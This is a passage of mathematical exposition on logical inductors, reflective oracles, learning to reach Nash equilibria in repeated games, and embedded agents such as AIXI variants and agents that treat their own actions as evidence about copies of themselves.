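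The bettors, or *traders*, are programs. Each day a trader submits a rule that gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices, including today's. For example, a trader can compare a sentence $\phi$ with "not not $\phi$", which means the same thing, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. It trades a number of shares of each equal to the price difference in dollars. At prices of 40 and 60 cents, it buys 0.2 shares for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares for 12 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 4 cents whether or not $\phi$ is true, even though its program contains no information about $\phi$.

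Traders face two restrictions. They must be *efficient*, meaning that the time they take to write the rule for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. The number of shares they trade must also vary continuously with the prices.

### What counts as beating the market

Shares in sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove never pay out, so a trader's winnings are hard to measure. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world on day $n$ is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that agrees with everything on the prover's list and treats words such as "and" and "not" correctly. It may still contradict the axioms in a way that the prover hasn't found yet.

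Write $T_i$ for the trader's deal on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of a set of holdings in the world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

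Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover confirms the sentence on day 11, the trader's worst plausible position is a loss of 5 dollars on day 10. From day 11 on, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed 5 dollars and its gains have no limit.

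The lower bound excludes traders that merely raise their stakes. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. Each round makes money, but this does not count as exploitation because the amount at risk grows without limit.

The gains, however, never have to be paid out in cash. A trader with one dollar could buy one share of a sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price converges to zero, the trader accumulates shares without limit and never spends more than its dollar. Unless the axioms refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all those shares pay. The trader would then exploit the market, so the price of a sentence that the axioms don't refute cannot converge to zero. The same argument with selling shows that the price of a sentence that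 the axioms don't prove cannot converge to a dollar.

The logical induction criterion weakens an older standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the bettor doesn't can construct such a set, so only a bettor with perfect mathematical knowledge is safe. The logical induction criterion protects only against unlimited losses to bookmakers that are efficient programs.

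### Patterns before proofs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues that a market like this should give sensible probabilities. If an efficient method could find a pattern in logic that the prices never came to reflect, a trader could use that method to exploit the market. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must eventually reflect every such pattern.

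Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes an astronomically long time to do so. The axioms can prove this for any particular input, by running the program, but not for all inputs at once. The prover may need until day one billion to confirm the claim for input 50. In a logical inductor, the day-$n$ price of the claim about input $n$ still approaches a dollar as $n$ grows. The separate prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" also come to add up to about a dollar, even if no efficient method can tell which is right. For digits of π so far out that no efficient method predicts them, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

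Each of these results holds because a trader could exploit the prices if it failed. If the three prices repeatedly added up to 95 cents, a trader could buy one share of each, wait for the prover to show that exactly one of them pays, and collect 5 cents each time. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So the price of every sentence converges, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limits obey the laws of probability.

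### Building the market

The algorithm has to withstand all of the infinitely many efficient traders, so it starts by listing them. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial. On day $n$, the algorithm runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows and uses any valid trading rule it has written by then. If there is none, the trader makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on the list at least once. Solomonoff's mixture is incomputable because no program can list exactly the measures that always give an answer. The time limit and the default of no trade avoid that problem here.

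Next the algorithm caps each trader's losses at a budget of $b$ dollars by scaling down any deal that could take the trader below $-b$ in some plausible world. If a trader with a budget of 4 dollars is already down 3 dollars in one world, and today's deal could cost another 2 dollars there, the algorithm halves the deal. Nobody knows in advance what budget a successful trader needs, so the algorithm runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, and the copies with budgets above that limit trade exactly as the original does.

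The algorithm then combines the copies into one big trader, the *trading firm*. Trader number $k$ joins on day $k$, and its copy with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The most the firm can ever lose is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If any copy could win without limit, so could the firm. Trader number 3 with a budget of 4 dollars, for example, has a weight of 1/128. Once it is up 1,280 dollars, it has earned the firm 10 dollars, of which the other copies can lose at most 2. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

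This last step uses Brouwer's theorem. Let $V(\phi)$ be a trial price for the sentence $\phi$ and $T(V)[\phi]$ the number of shares of $\phi$ that the firm would buy at the trial prices, with sales counted as negative. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, without leaving the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{fix}(V)(\phi) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\bigr).$$

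The firm trades finitely many sentences a day, so the possible price lists form a cube with one dimension per sentence. The adjustment maps this cube into itself, and it is continuous because the firm's rule is continuous. By Brouwer's theorem, it leaves some price list unchanged. If the firm buys a sentence at those prices, the price must already be a dollar, or the adjustment would have raised it. A share bought for a dollar cannot make a profit. If the firm sells a sentence, the price must be zero, so the firm gets nothing for the share. The firm's gain for the day is therefore at most zero in every world.

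A small case shows how the prices settle. Say the firm contains just two traders and one sentence. The first has weight 1/4 and buys $0.9 - p$ shares at price $p$, and the second has weight 1/8 and buys $0.3 - p$ shares. The firm as a whole buys

$$\tfrac14(0.9 - p) + \tfrac18(0.3 - p) = 0.2625 - 0.375p,$$

which is zero at 70 cents. At that price the first trader's weighted purchase of 0.05 shares exactly matches the second's sale.

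If a single trader replaces them, buying one share below 50 cents and selling one share at 50 cents or more, the adjustment sends every price below 50 cents to a dollar and every other price to zero. This is the rain town's reaction function, which has no fixed point. With one sentence, the continuity requirement guarantees a fixed point, just as continuity in defensive forecasting lets the intermediate value theorem find a price at which Skeptic bets nothing. Brouwer's theorem extends this to many sentences whose trades depend on one another's prices.

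The algorithm only needs to approximate the fixed point. On day $n$, it goes through all finite lists of fractional prices and takes the first one at which the firm could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Lists close enough to the fixed point qualify, so the search always ends. The firm's total gains stay below $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a fixed point, between an oracle and the predictor that consults it.

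### The price of the sentence

For a chosen threshold $p$, let $\chi_n$ be the sentence

$$\chi_n:\quad \text{“the price of } \chi_n \text{ on day } n \text{ is below } p\text{”}.$$

Arithmetic can describe programs, including the inductor, so a standard method of Kurt Gödel's produces such a sentence for every day. Each one is decidable, because anyone can run the algorithm up to day $n$, read off the price, and check whether $\chi_n$ is true. With a threshold of 50%, $\chi_n$ follows the rain town's rule.

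Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ converges to $p$. Take $p$ = 80%, and suppose the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. On day $n$, a trader could buy nothing at 80 cents or more, one share at $80 - 100/n$ cents or less, and a proportional fraction in between. On day 100, for example, it would buy nothing at 80 cents, half a share at 79.5 cents and a whole share at 79 cents. It buys only when the price is below 80 cents, which makes $\chi_n$ true, so every share it buys will pay a dollar.

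The prover may take a very long time to confirm this because it has to work through the inductor's own computation. Until then, the share is worthless in some plausible worlds. The trader therefore never holds more than one unsettled share, which keeps its possible loss below a dollar. Each time a share settles, the trader waits for the next day with a low price and buys again. It makes at least 25 cents on each full share bought at 75 cents or less, and there are infinitely many such days, so it would exploit the market.

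If the price were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, a second trader could sell. Whenever the price is above 80 cents, $\chi_n$ is false, and the seller keeps the whole price. The same argument works for any margin smaller than 5 cents, so the price must converge to 80 cents.

On any given day the price is either below the threshold or not, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as so close to 80 cents that traders cannot tell which side of the threshold it will fall on. To any efficient inspection, it looks 80% likely to be below. If that seemed any more likely, traders would buy the sentence, and if it seemed any less likely, they would sell. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to have less than 80% confidence in this very claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow. Confidence above 80% would make the claim false and confidence below 80% would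 make it true, so your confidence would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't say how the scanner would read it.

The theorem behind this picture is slightly weaker. It guarantees only that the share of true sentences among $\chi_1, \chi_2, \dots, \chi_n$ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. The share might keep drifting away and returning, but if it converges, it converges to 80%. It is sure to converge if we count only the sentences from days spaced so widely that an efficient program can check each result before the next one is due.

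Suppose the price is 79.99 cents on four days out of five and 80.01 cents on the fifth. The sentence is true on the first four days and false on the last. A bettor who reads the exact price and switches abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents makes 20.01 cents on each of the first four shares and 80.01 cents on the fifth, about 1.60 dollars in total. The trader with the rule for day 100 buys only a hundredth of a share on each of the four days and makes less than a cent. Traders may sharpen their rules over time, even to a width of $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, so the price has to move closer and closer to the threshold. The inductor can keep up because it receives all the rules before it sets the day's price.

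A logical inductor does much better on ordinary claims about its own prices. Consider the claim "today's price of $\phi_n$ is between 60 and 70 cents". The claim's price approaches a dollar if the price of $\phi_n$ is inside that range by some margin, and zero if it is outside by some margin. The margins can shrink to nothing over time. This guarantee doesn't cover a price right at the edge of the range, which is where the price of the self-referential sentence always ends up.

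The inductor can also use its own future prices as evidence without contradiction. Roughly speaking, its probability for a sentence, given that the price will later be above 95 cents, is at least 95%. But suppose a sentence is true only if its own price on some later day is below 50 cents. Today's price for "the sentence is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" goes to zero, as it should, since the two halves contradict each other. The inductor's probability for the sentence, given that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, is roughly 50%.

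### Why this doesn't contradict Putnam

The inductor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. With a threshold of 50%, the sentences $\chi_1, \chi_2, \dots$ are in effect its defeating sequence. In the long run, the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is wrong by about 50 points every time. Later prices of the same sentence converge to a dollar or to zero, but only because the prover eventually proves or disproves it.

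The inductor does guarantee that no efficient trader can turn these errors into unlimited profit. A program can get the right answers by running the inductor and comparing the price with 50 cents, but an efficient trader cannot do this in time. If a trader could compute the price of $\chi_n$ within its time allowance on day $n$, it could work out whether $\chi_n$ was true before submitting its rule, then buy or sell one share accordingly, whatever the price. A fixed order like this is continuous, so the rules allow it. By holding one unsettled share at a time, the trader would exploit the market, which the guarantee rules out. The price of $\chi_n$ must therefore take longer to compute than any polynomial in $n$ allows, so every logical inductor has to be slower than the traders that test it.

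This workaround restricts who may bet against the forecasts, but not how the world may react to them. The truth of $\chi_n$ depends on the inductor's entire computation, which no trader can reproduce in time. Someone with more computing power could run the inductor ahead of time and win money from it every day. Any computable forecaster must lose to some bettor, so this is hardly a flaw in the definition, but it matters for an agent whose rivals can simulate it.

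### Predicting data in the limit

A logical inductor can also predict sequences of bits. Add symbols $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ to the language that the axioms never mention, and let each stand for one bit of an unknown sequence. For a string $\sigma$, let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ be the limit of the price of "the sequence starts with $\sigma$". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant $C > 0$ and every string,

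$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) \ge C \cdot M(\sigma),$$

where $M$ is the universal semimeasure from Levin's version of Solomonoff induction. If $C$ is 1/1024, the limit prices lose at most 10 bits more than $M$ on any sequence.

The proof again relies on gains that exist only in plausible worlds. If the inequality failed for every $C$, some strings would be priced far too low. For each number $k$, a trader could spend up to a dollar on strings priced at less than $1/(2k+2)$ of their probability under $M$, because it can approximate that probability from below. With $k = 99$, every dollar spent buys shares with an average payout of at least 200 dollars under $M$. On some sequence, the shares must pay at least the average, and the prover never rules that sequence out because the bits don't appear in the axioms. A single trader that combines shrinking fractions of these traders risks at most a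 dollar in total and has no limit on its plausible gains.

The reverse inequality fails because the limit prices give positive probability to a set that has probability zero under $M$. This set consists of the sequences that correctly separate all programs that print 0 from all programs that print 1, which no computable sequence can do.

This result is stronger than what Solomonoff's predictor achieves, but it concerns the limit prices, which nobody can compute. A program can compute only the prices for day 1, day 2 and so on, so Sterkenburg's objection to approximating an ideal predictor also applies here. One could instead let the prover announce each bit as it arrives, for example from a webcam. The inductor would then forecast in real time, but it would be protected only against efficient traders.

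### How little a finite record reveals

All these results concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if someone sets every price to zero on day 23, or ruins the prices on each of the first million days. No finite record can therefore show that a program fails the criterion, or that it is about to start giving sensible answers. Defensive forecasting is much better in this respect, because its error bound holds after any number of days.

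No implementation can have a comparable bound. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, trying smaller and smaller margins and looking for a day after the calculated one when the price is below a dollar by more than the margin. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than a dollar. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem.

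The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. If the firm trades 100 sentences, there are $2^{100}$ ways of making them true or false, and the algorithm checks each candidate price list against all of them. It also can't focus on a question that someone wants answered. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, whose basic idea of weighting many experts by their record became common in machine learning. They hope that a limited version, with simple traders and approximate prices, might work in a narrow field.

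The criterion doesn't choose among several self-consistent prices, either. If the sentence is reversed, so that it is true when its price today is *above* 50 cents, a price of one dollar makes it true and a price of zero makes it false. Both prices are then exactly right, and neither lets a trader profit. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one acceptable price list, and the algorithm takes the first one its search finds, so the order in which a programmer listed the fractions can determine whether the sentence is true. This is harmless in arithmetic, but it would be harmful if the price were the published chance of a bank run, because the choice of price could affect whether the run happened.

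### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor prices sentences but doesn't choose actions. An agent could choose actions using its conditional prices, such as the probability of arriving on time given that the agent takes the bridge. But if the agent's program never takes the bridge, the prover will eventually refute the condition. The condition's price then falls toward zero, and the conditional probability becomes a ratio of two numbers close to zero, for which Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee. The agent could avoid a good bridge forever because nothing corrects its bad estimate.

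*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead. Its agents face a series of decision problems, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents, and cannot work out every relevant mathematical fact. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the high rewards they promise. Such an agent can't permanently reject the bridge based only on an untested estimate, because it has to keep trying the hypotheses that recommend crossing it. The requirement suits decisions that recur and mistakes the agent can recover from. It is much less attractive if the bridge might collapse, and policy regret has the same problem when one opening move can raise every later loss.

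In a game, the agent's environment consists of other players who are trying to predict it. For this case, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result about which outcomes repeated play can sustain. Their theorem describes the strategies that such agents can converge to. Folk theorems usually allow a wide range of outcomes, some much better for everyone than others.

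## Reflective oracles and agents that predict one another

In the game of matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and otherwise the mismatcher wins. Suppose both players are programs with copies of each other's code. The matcher runs the mismatcher's program to predict its move, but that program starts by running the matcher's program, which starts by running the mismatcher's again. The simulations never end, so neither player moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess which cup holds the poison by working out what his opponent expects him to think.

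Each player here is an environment that reacts to the other's predictions. Game theorists usually end the regress of predictions by assuming that the players choose a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of matching pennies, this means that both toss fair coins. But the assumption doesn't explain why a player who is unsure about the opponent would toss a fair coin. Someone who has noticed that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually plays rock will play paper instead of choosing at random.

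### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that learning can lead players to an equilibrium. In their model, players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every past move. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always chooses what looks best given those beliefs. Suppose every player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a *grain of truth*. The players then learn to predict one another, and their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy.

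The condition is hard to meet because each player's actual strategy is a best response to that player's own prior, so a set of possible strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the example's set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the set.

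The example fails if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, because the set no longer contains the best response. Adding that response too changes what the other player has to consider possible, and therefore changes that player's best response, which may also be missing from the set.

Putnam's argument rules out the set of all computable strategies. A computable matcher that learned to predict every computable opponent should eventually win almost every round, but for any computable matcher, some computable opponent limits it to at most half the rounds. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

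### What Nachbar and Foster and Young assumed

Two impossibility results suggested that no large set would work. The economist John Nachbar published his in 1997 and extended it in 2005. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary, he showed that a set of strategies cannot meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The set is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
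- Every randomizing strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart in the set, which makes only moves that the randomizing strategy makes with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the set.

The theorem covers repeated games in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player gains by seeing the opponent's move before choosing. Matching pennies is a simple example of the conflict when the matcher's best response is deterministic. The mismatcher might be using that same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The matcher would then lose every round, although a matcher who had learned to predict the mismatcher would win every round.

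Dean Foster, who had proved with Vohra that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated, published the other result with Peyton Young in 2001. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if two moves have exactly the same expected payoff, and the added numbers make the probability of an exact tie zero. The players therefore don't randomize in matching pennies. If they could predict each other, each would choose the winning reply to the other's next move, which is impossible because only one of them can win. So they never learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

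### An oracle that may toss a coin

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that players can consult instead of simulating one another. A question to the oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$: does $T$, given $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$? The program may toss coins. It may also consult the oracle, even about itself. Writing $T^O$ for the program when it has access to the oracle $O$, Leike and colleagues require that

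$$\Pr[T^O(x) = 1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1 \ (\text{yes}),$$

$$\Pr[T^O(x) = 0] > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0 \ (\text{no}).$$

In every other case the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random. This happens when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly $p$, and can also happen when the program sometimes runs forever. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.3 and no for any $p$ above 0.5, but its answer is unconstrained for $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

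Now take a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 0. So $q$ must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the oracle may answer randomly. With a threshold of 80%, the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time, and the program would output 1 with probability 80%. A logical inductor's price for the self-referential sentence with that threshold also approaches 80%.

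The program behaves much like the rain town, except that the town reads a number and the program gets only a yes or a no. The program can narrow down its own probability to any precision by querying the oracle at other thresholds, but it can never confirm that the value is exactly 1/2. A reflective oracle helps agents that predict one another in private, but a weather office that had one would still have no correct forecast to publish in the rain town.

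A reflective oracle settles matching pennies. Each player is a program that queries the oracle once and doesn't run the other program. The matcher queries whether the mismatcher is more likely than not to show heads, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The mismatcher makes the same query about the matcher and does the reverse. If the mismatcher were more likely to show heads, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Any other bias in either player leads to the same kind of contradiction, so both must show heads exactly half the time.

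### Finding the oracle

Such an oracle can exist because its answer is free at the threshold. For the program that does the opposite, the required answer is 1 when $q$ is below 1/2 and 0 when $q$ is above it, which is the same as the rain town's reaction function. But at $q = 1/2$, the oracle may answer yes with any probability between 0 and 1. On a graph, this fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2. The existence proof by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano applies a fixed-point argument to all possible questions at once.

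That proof doesn't provide a way to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a search that approaches one.

1. Number all the possible questions.
2. At level $k$, consider tables that answer the first $k$ questions, with each probability of yes rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. A table at level 10 has ten entries in steps of 1/1024.
3. Test a table by running the programs in its questions for $k$ steps. If what they have output by then already contradicts an answer, reject the table.
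4. If a table passes, look for one at the next level that passes and whose answers to the old questions are almost the same. If there is none, go back and try another.

Each level has finitely many tables, and rounding an actual reflective oracle produces tables that pass at every level. The search therefore returns to any given level only finitely many times, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. This oracle is limit computable, like Solomonoff's forecasts, and in both cases nobody can tell how close the current answers are to the final ones.

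A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it is weaker than a halting oracle. If it could determine which programs halt, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about that same program instead of asking for it. The program could then do the opposite, with no coin toss to prevent this, so no answer would be consistent.

### Getting the best responses into the set

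The strategies in Wyeth and colleagues' set are programs that read the record of play, can consult the oracle, and output the next move. Some of them run forever on some records, and no program can remove exactly those from the set, which makes Solomonoff's mixture incomputable. The oracle makes removing them unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues define the oracle slightly more strictly, requiring its answers for each program and record to switch from yes to no at a single value of $p$. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, this value might be 0.4. The switching point serves as the program's probability of outputting 1, and the rest is the probability of outputting 0. A player can find the point as precisely as necessary by querying the oracle and repeatedly halving the range that contains it, without running the program.

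A player's beliefs about an opponent are a mixture of these strategies, and the mixture must also be in the set. This is difficult because each prediction is a ratio, as with Levin's mixture. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that contains its own code and queries the oracle for the denominator, which is the probability the program gave to the record so far. That probability comes from earlier predictions, which depend only on shorter records, so the definition isn't circular.

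The last step is to choose a move. Payoffs far in the future count for little, so a player can calculate the expected value of heads and of tails to any desired precision. But no finite precision can confirm that the two values are equal, and a player who waited to find out might never move. Leike and colleagues avoid this by scaling the values to lie between 0 and 1 and constructing a program that outputs 1 with probability

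$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1\bigr).$$

The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 50% and shows heads if the answer is yes. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 55%, so the player shows heads. If the values are equal, the probability is 50% and the oracle may randomize between yes and no with any probabilities. Both moves are then equally good, so the player loses nothing by following the oracle's answer.

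The best response is thus a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the set, which also contains every computable strategy. Players whose priors give positive probability to every strategy in the set have a grain of truth, even when their opponents reason the same way.

### From beliefs to equilibrium

Wyeth and colleagues combine this set with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If Bayesian players with such priors repeat a known, computable game forever, their play almost surely comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up close to tossing fair coins. This is surprising because a Bayesian never has a reason to prefer randomizing. It happens because if the mismatcher kept leaning towards heads, the matcher would learn this and always show heads, and the mismatcher would learn that in turn. The players can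 go on predicting each other only if each player's two moves have equal expected payoffs, in which case the oracle's random answer determines the move.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply, because the set doesn't meet his condition about deterministic counterparts. The set contains a strategy, similar to the construction Putnam used to defeat predictors, that consults the oracle in round $t$ about program number $t$ on the list and makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them in at least one round.

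Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the payoffs have to be computable, so nobody can add an arbitrary real number to them. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle can produce ties itself, so the result doesn't rely on conveniently round payoffs. The oracle sets the switching points of programs that may run forever. These programs are part of the players' beliefs, so the oracle can set the switching points to make two moves exactly equal in value. This seems sufficient as mathematics, but it means that the players randomize because the oracle finely adjusted their beliefs before the first round.

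### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues construct two Bayesian players for matching pennies whose priors cover the whole set but are *dogmatic*, meaning that each player is almost certain that departing from a particular routine will bring a reward of zero forever. The matcher's routine is to repeat heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher's is to always show heads. The matcher therefore wins two rounds in three and the mismatcher wins the third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither tries because each expects zero reward for deviating, so neither discovers that this punishment doesn't exist. Their play never approaches an equilibrium, even though their predictions of what actually happens become accurate.

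The remedy is to make the players experiment. Under *Thompson sampling*, a player draws a hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all players do this, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1 over time. The players don't need to know the rules of the game, how many opponents they have, or even whether they have any. Their strategies are also limit computable.

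The guarantee compares each player's performance with the best still possible from the current position, so a player who destroys something valuable while experimenting can still satisfy it by making the best of what remains. Policy regret would include that loss. The equilibrium is also weak, because players don't learn what the others would do in situations that never arise.

### AIXI inside its own world

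Reflective oracles also matter for a single agent that must model a world containing itself. The standard theoretical agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It predicts with a version of Solomonoff's mixture and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, it stands outside its world, receiving observations and rewards and sending back actions, so nothing in the world can overwrite its program. AIXI is also harder to compute than any world in its mixture, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, and its predictions in such a world need not converge to the truth.

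The obvious fix is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history of actions and observations as a single sequence. But the agent that chooses the actions is outside the mixture, so the usual guarantees don't cover the actions. They therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

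In their example, the environment copies the agent's action as the reward, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. For some incomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this simple rule. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards, given the actions, falls to zero, even though the rule makes every reward certain. If the mixture's predictions are rescaled at every step to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic, computable environment, whatever the actions are. Whether the rescaled version can also learn environments that involve chance is an open question.

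Joint AIXI may avoid the problem in this example, because the agent chooses its own actions and might never produce the troublesome sequence. But the example shows that ordinary Solomonoff induction gives an agent no general guarantee about a history that depends partly on its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the better solution is a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent is itself one of those programs, so there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's.

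In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed another design, Self-AIXI, which replaces long-range planning with self-prediction. The agent holds beliefs about which strategy it is following, uses them to predict its own later actions, and picks the next action with the best expected result given those predictions. Catt and colleagues had to assume that the agent considered the resulting strategy possible. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles provide a set of strategies for which this assumption holds. Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI needs a further technical condition, and nobody has yet shown that any such set satisfies it.

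### Treating one's own action as evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper from a team at Google, removes this separation. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations, so an action can be evidence about other agents that might be running similar programs.

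The effect is clearest when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting, because the agent's choice cannot influence the copy's and defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that is the best evidence of a high payoff. That action is cooperating, because it shows that the copy cooperates too, which gives the agent 2 instead of 1. The Google team builds its agents on the evidential theory.

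An agent may not know that it faces a copy. In one of the team's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy drawn from that prior would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the agents begin to cooperate if

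$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}.$$

With the payoffs above, this point comes when each agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Every round of matching moves is evidence that the other is a copy, because two unrelated strategies would probably have differed by now.

Suppose $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95/2^k$, so that 5% of strategies would defect forever. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the probability of facing a copy rises from 10% to 17%, 28%, 40% and, after four rounds, just over 50%. The agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If $\alpha$ is 4%, the probability never exceeds about 45%, and they defect forever. Each agent's predictions become accurate in both cases, so we cannot use accuracy to show that one starting belief was better. As the team points out, changing an agent's prior changes its behaviour, and so changes the universe it is trying to predict.

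The team argues that an agent should start with a fairly high $\alpha$, for the same reason that Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to short programs. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. Simpler universes get more weight, so such a prior always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. This is a good reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously, but a weaker reason to expect cooperation from the agents that people are likely to build, which may resemble each other only in part.

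The team's agents also settle into a new kind of equilibrium. Each does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The cooperating copies believe that if one of them defected, the other would too, but they never test this because they never defect. If a fault in one agent's hardware turned a single "cooperate" into "defect", the other agent would still cooperate in that round, and the faulty agent would collect 3. The dogmatic players of matching pennies also rely on a belief they never test, but theirs makes them worse off.

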